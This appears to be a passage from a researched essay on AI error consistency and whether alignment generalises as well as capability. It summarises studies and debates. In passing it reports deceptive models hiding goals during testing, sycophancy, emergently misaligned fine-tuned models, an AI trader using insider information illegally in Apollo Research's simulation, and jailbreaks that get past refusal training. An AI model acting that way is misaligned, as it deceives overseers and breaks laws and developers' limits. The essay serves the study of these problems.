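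Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the study's own data. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had higher incoherence than the smallest. But four other measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, including how often two attempts at a question disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. Larger models therefore vary less on hard questions, even if variation accounts for a larger share of their remaining errors. This flaw in the measure doesn't easily explain the result on reasoning length. It raises the incoherence scores of accurate models, but models were less accurate on questions that took longer reasoning.

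In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, and counted self-consistent errors separately from errors that varied between samples. An error was self-consistent if the model's preferred answer was wrong and 15 further random samples all matched it in meaning. Errors that varied became much less common as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. This fits Hägele and colleagues' results on easy questions, where the share of variable errors fell with size.

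Evidence from agents, which take many actions, is less favourable to large models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary because they have more ways to approach a task.

### The dispute over what incoherence means

In everyday language, an incoherent person contradicts themselves or works against their own aims. RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the study's measure doesn't capture this. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent despite its low error rate, though that low rate wouldn't show that the model was safe.

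RobertM also objects that the conclusions go beyond the experiments. The small optimisers missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, which is different from a capable system pursuing a goal of its own. RobertM adds that coherence stayed the same or improved in most of the comparisons by size. The study also gives little attention to models that behave well during testing so that they can pursue another goal later.

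A co-author of the study replied in the discussion that the measure covers only what errors look like, not how many there are. The co-author argued that a model with high variance and low bias would be safer because any unwanted goal would differ from one attempt to the next, whereas a deceptive model would consistently reach the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. However, deception would show up this way only if the unwanted outcome appeared during the test, and a model hiding its goal would avoid that.

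The author replied that incoherence clearly rose with size in two of the three settings. But one of these was the experiment with small optimisers, and the other was an opinion survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Results from the third setting, real language models, were mixed.

The author accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relation to model intelligence as inconsistent. They still see their results as some evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents, and they say the effect of long tasks is their most robust finding. Their reading of the data is reasonable, but experiments on 2025 models are only weak evidence about much more capable systems.

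Another objection is that the measure counts different kinds of failure together. During a long task, a model may lose track of an instruction, fail to check something it could easily have looked up, or weigh two conflicting principles badly. One critic suggested repeating the instruction just before the decision, which should correct the first failure but not the others.

Some variation isn't a failure. Graham and colleagues point out that a question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the answers. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4o had to choose between saving people from one country and saving people from another. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

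To get closer to the everyday meaning, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that should each have one clear reading and a clear or important answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into positions that no single person could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A GPT-4.1 model that they had fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and described itself as five incompatible characters when asked who it was.

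Research on emergent misalignment usually reports the share of bad answers, but a model that gives 20% bad answers may not have a stable bad character. However, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell from 94% to 78%, so some of its contradictions may come from a general loss of ability.

### Rules and facts

Errors on both rules and facts can either repeat or vary, as some examples from earlier sections show.

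| | The same error each time | A different error each time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Preferring the usual function names in a program that swaps them | Counting two Ds in "DEEPSEEK" on one attempt and three on another |
| Fact | Citing an author called Smith on every topic | Giving three different dates for the same person's birthday |

The classification also depends on what researchers compare. The three birthdays were all wrong, so scoring them only as right or wrong would show pure bias, while comparing the dates themselves would show a lot of variance. Comparing the answers themselves is more useful when a model guesses at facts, because scattered answers suggest that the model hasn't learned the correct one.

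A model may also have stored a fact that it can't retrieve reliably. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions reworded without changing their meaning. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't explain differences in their answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% with the original wording and averaged 37.4% across the different wordings. Although these averages are close, many individual answers changed. Across all the models and tests, up to 23% of questions had a different result in the original wording than in the majority of versions. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

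With rules, the main complication is task length. Suppose a model applies a rule correctly 99% of the time and can't correct its slips. It will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Cutting the slip rate to 0.1% raises the success rate on the 100-step task to 90%. Errors on a rule can therefore become very rare on short problems and still be common on long ones, even when the model knows the rule.

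### What repeated attempts can repair

If a model's errors vary between attempts, running it several times and taking the most common answer can help. A reliable way to check answers helps more, because then only one attempt has to be right. The table assumes 11 independent attempts at a question with one possible wrong answer.

| Chance of being right on one attempt | Majority of 11 is right | At least one of 11 is right |
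|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 8% | 98% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong, but checking each answer can still find the occasional right one. A program such as Lean can check proofs. Neither method helps when every attempt fails. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, where averaging more answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number but left the bias unchanged. Voting would also fail to remove consistent errors learned from the training signal, such as agreeing with a mistaken user.

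Current models still make errors that repetition can't fix. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analysis in several stages. In one category of tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either in all three attempts or in none, so it gained nothing from trying again. In other categories, some agents' results varied a lot between attempts.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question can't expose errors that it always repeats. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that treats disagreement between answers as a sign of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that the model repeated, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

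A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added information from a second model's internal activity to a trained detector, its score on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. This method may become less effective as models grow, since Hägele and colleagues cite studies in which larger models' errors were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

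Repetition is also impractical when an action can't be undone. A developer can have a model write ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes the tests, but an agent can't do the same with emails it has already sent. In such cases, any comparison or check has to happen before the agent acts.

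## Human values: a pattern to infer or a list to store

Models often have to act in situations that their developers didn't foresee. How well they behave there depends partly on whether human values follow from a few principles or are a long list of separate preferences. If values follow from principles, a model that has learned those principles can work out what to do, much as it can add two numbers it has never seen together. If values are a list, a model can handle every case in its training correctly and still get the next one wrong.

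### The case for a list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that specifying human values takes a lot of information. Nate Soares, who later led the institute, argues that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good conduct will. Their combined argument has four premises.

Premise 1: Human values consist of many separate facts that no short rule generates.

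Premise 2: Leaving out a few of these facts can destroy most of the value.

Premise 3: Good reasoning does have a simple core, and training on almost any task helps to teach it.

Premise 4: The world corrects a capable system's false beliefs but not its mistaken goals.

Conclusion: As AI systems become more capable, their capabilities generalise further than their alignment.

For the first premise, Arbital's *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. A powerful system designed only to maximize happiness would have no reason to preserve freedom, even as a source of happiness, if it could keep brains in a state of maximum happiness. If its developers ruled that out, it might put people in a pleasant simulation, and the developers would have to specify that relationships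 should be real. Each correction adds something that the system couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

Arbital also uses a counting argument. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and only about one in 10²⁴ can be shortened by ten bytes or more. But this applies to strings chosen at random. Human values came from evolution and culture, which both tend to leave patterns, so the argument is only a weak reason to expect that values can't be compressed.

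The thesis is only that nobody can write down a short and adequate goal for an AI in advance. Arbital accepts that an AI might learn complex values from data. Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. A critic of the optimists guesses in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that a description of human values would take less than a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, that would fit into 4 billion parameters. The remaining concern on Arbital is that the training examples may leave some details undecided.

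The second premise makes such gaps dangerous. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares them to one wrong digit in a ten-digit phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Arbital's example is an AI that knows everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to experience it.

How much is lost when an AI is missing one value depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter equally, and an AI divides 100 units of effort evenly among only nine of them. If the total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, it is 30.0, only 5% less than the 31.6 from dividing the effort among all ten. If the total is the product of the amounts, it is zero. Consciousness works like the product, because nothing else on the list is worth much without it. It is less obvious that beauty or adventure does. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe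 AI motivations need to be?* also argues that motives unlike ours could be safe enough, since image classifiers can be reliable without processing pictures as people do.

### Why ability might generalise further

Arbital describes the core of good reasoning as a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same reasoning later led them to general relativity. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that many kinds of training push a system towards this core but leave its goal undetermined.

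*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, explains how training mistakes could affect a model's abilities and values differently. A model trained by mistake on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data still learns something useful. But if developers mean to reward sincerity and their raters prefer agreeable answers, the model learns the wrong value.

The same essay supports the fourth premise with two imagined flaws. One model has learned to start its answers to logarithm problems with a 2. When it uses such an answer to model a bridge, the calculation fails and the model can trace the mistake. Another model has learned to be nice but also to make people depend on it. It may notice this desire, but no failed calculation shows that it is wrong, so whether the model tries to change depends on what it already wants.

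Soares draws a similar comparison with evolution, which selected people for having offspring. People became capable enough to understand this and then invented contraception. Quintin Pope, one of the optimists, rejects the analogy because evolution and neural network training work too differently. The fourth premise doesn't depend on the analogy, but it does assume that nobody is correcting the system's goals. Developers do correct them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this dispute, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. The premise is much more plausible for a system that works alone for months than for a chatbot whose developers retrain it regularly.

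### The case for a pattern

Beren Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. The reward models used in post-training are often small additions to a large language model, which suggests that the large model already contains most of what they need. A cautious system can also treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, but no policy that simple would let it get things done.

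The comparison with proofs works best when the judge can see the whole outcome. To judge a plan, a model has to predict its consequences, which requires much of the ability needed to make the plan. Millidge also concedes that a model trained hard against a reward model may exploit the reward model's errors. This can be serious, as with sycophancy, where training can greatly amplify a weak preference in the ratings.

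Pope and Nora Belrose argue in "AI is easy to control" that values can't be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Steven Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that children have innate drives that help make them sociable. A language model has no such drives, so a child's quick progress is weak evidence about how easily a model would adopt the same values. However, a model reads far more about right and wrong than any child hears. Byrnes also points out that Pope and Belrose's case depends on future AI being trained much like today's language models.

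The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, gives a more general reason to expect that models will learn human concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their individual positions hardly affect anything at a distance. Temperature and pressure summarise most of what matters, so very different learners should all discover them. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* describes an optimistic version of the hypothesis in which human values are also natural abstractions.

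Studies that Hägele and colleagues cite found that larger models' errors are more alike. This is consistent with convergence, although training on much the same text could also explain it. "Harm" is probably a less natural category than temperature, because it depends on what people care about, but it will still help a model predict what people write.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

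Soares never disputed that AI would learn what people want. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares objects that Belrose and Pope confuse knowing what people want with caring about it. Pope replied that their argument was that values are easy to connect to a model's decisions as well as easy to learn, so a model should become aligned before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

Knowledge of common values resembles knowledge of other frequent, regular patterns. Many texts condemn cruelty and broken promises in different situations, so a model can learn the pattern and apply it to new cases, and larger models should do this better. But this knowledge is as useful for predicting what a villain will say as what a decent person will say, so a model can reach lower pretraining loss without preferring decent conduct.

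Early experience with post-training fits this. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The larger model had presumably learned more about what people want, but OpenAI had not trained it to provide that. Conversely, the models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, though they are unlikely to have lost what they had learned about what people consider wrong.

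Still, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the way pretraining text describes AI systems influences how a model trained on it behaves, and that the effect persists through post-training. It also cites evidence that models tend to revert to behavior from pretraining when developers train them further. This supports Pope's view that a language model's knowledge and conduct are closely connected. But pretraining text includes a great deal of fiction and research about AI systems that behave badly, so the connection can also work against alignment.

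Training may also favour a cruder version of what people value. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns of this using a theory of Bayesian inference in which a simple solution can beat a more accurate one. In the theory's usual approximation, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest value of

cost = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a faithful solution differs from a crude one only in rare cases, so its average loss is just 0.001 lower, while its λ is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, the faithful solution lowers the loss term by 10 but raises the complexity term by 92, so the crude one has the lower total. With a million examples, the faithful solution lowers the loss term by 1,000 and raises the complexity term by only 138, so it has the lower total.

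More data therefore helps with rare cases, as it does with rare facts, but not if the two solutions give the same answers throughout training. "Be honest" and "seem honest to the raters" differ only when the raters can be fooled, and in those cases the raters reward seeming honest. The formula describes ideal Bayesian inference, which real training only approximates, but this problem doesn't depend on the formula.

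### What jailbreaks show

Developers train models to refuse clearly harmful requests, yet people keep finding prompts that get around this training. The essay on jailbreaking treats this as a test of the optimistic view that models easily adopt common values. "Don't help people do obvious, serious harm" is a simple rule that occurs often in text, and developers reinforce it heavily. If the optimistic view were right, models should follow this rule however someone words the request. The essay concludes that they have instead learned narrower cues for when to refuse.

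One reply is that many jailbreaks deceive the model about the facts. If someone invents a situation in which helping would be right, a model that believes the story may have good values but poor judgement. However, some successful prompts contain no such story. Another reply is that the prompt gets the model to play a different character, while its usual character remains well behaved. That may be true, but users need the whole system to be safe.

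It may also be unclear to a model which instruction applies when a user's request conflicts with the developer's limits. A trading simulation by Apollo Research gives this some support. Under pressure from its managers, an AI trader sometimes used inside information illegally. The rate was close to 0% when its instructions strongly discouraged this and close to 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Confusion about what the managers wanted could explain the rates in between. But a trader that breaks the law whenever its instructions encourage it has learned to follow instructions without adopting the value behind the law.

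The research organisation FAR.AI found that larger models weren't consistently harder to jailbreak without explicit safety training, although they needed fewer examples to learn from attacks. In Queen and Zou's retest, jailbreaks were less effective against newer models but still worked. These results are strong evidence that models don't apply the rule reliably, and weaker evidence about what they would do when nobody is trying to mislead them.

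### Values that few people write about

Values also differ between people and cultures, and many of these differences have to be learned individually. A visitor can't work out from general principles who should speak first at a village funeral, or whether a guest should refuse a second helping. If models learn such customs as they learn other rare facts, larger models should know more of them, starting with those people write about most. Even the largest models would not know customs that nobody has written down.

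Local values can partly be inferred from principles, however. A religion's dietary laws, for example, may follow principles that settle thousands of individual questions, so a model that knows the principles needs to store only the exceptions. But the model may have seen too few examples to learn the principles. A shortage of examples may also explain why models formed Catalan plurals less accurately than Spanish ones in Pantelidou and colleagues' tests. Small communities' values also appear in less text, though values may not follow the same pattern as plurals.

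A model that doesn't know a local custom will probably fall back on a more common one, much as a child who hasn't learned "went" says "goed". Average scores can hide these errors. Suppose 95% of a test's questions concern majority views and the rest concern small groups. A model that gets 98% of the majority questions right but only 40% of the others still scores about 95% overall.

A model that has learned both views may still express only one. If a small majority of raters prefer blunt advice to tactful advice, strong training on their ratings can amplify that preference, as it does with sycophancy, until the model is nearly always blunt. Training a larger model on the same ratings would reward the same bluntness. Telling the model the user's preferences, or having it ask about them, would help more than making it larger, because following a stated preference is a general skill that also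 works for customs missing from the training text.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

High scores on moral questions don't favour either side, as Soares pointed out in 2022, because both expect capable models to know the answers. Better evidence would come from training models of different sizes in the same way and testing both what they know about values and how they act in unfamiliar situations. The results would favour Soares if larger models knew more about values but acted no better, and Millidge, Belrose and Pope if conduct improved as much as knowledge, even in situations very different from the training examples.

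Another test is whether correcting one kind of misconduct also corrects others, as it should if good conduct is a single pattern. The results so far are mixed. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on health conversations improved conduct on most unrelated tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on thousands of examples of good behaviour improved conduct little, even in similar scenarios, unless the responses explained the reasons.

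Researchers could test the fourth premise more directly by giving a model a faulty method of calculation and a slightly wrong goal, then letting it work for a long time without outside correction. Soares would expect the model to abandon the faulty method and keep the goal. If models regularly noticed and corrected such goals themselves, the argument that capability generalises further would be much weaker.

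Soares also said that seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a collapse in alignment might be persuasive. Models have since become capable enough to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which counts somewhat in the optimists' favour. But Soares was mainly concerned with systems that could reshape the world without human help, and people still supervise today's models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that people can still check current models by reading their output. Good conduct under those conditions is weaker evidence of how systems would behave if nobody could check their work.
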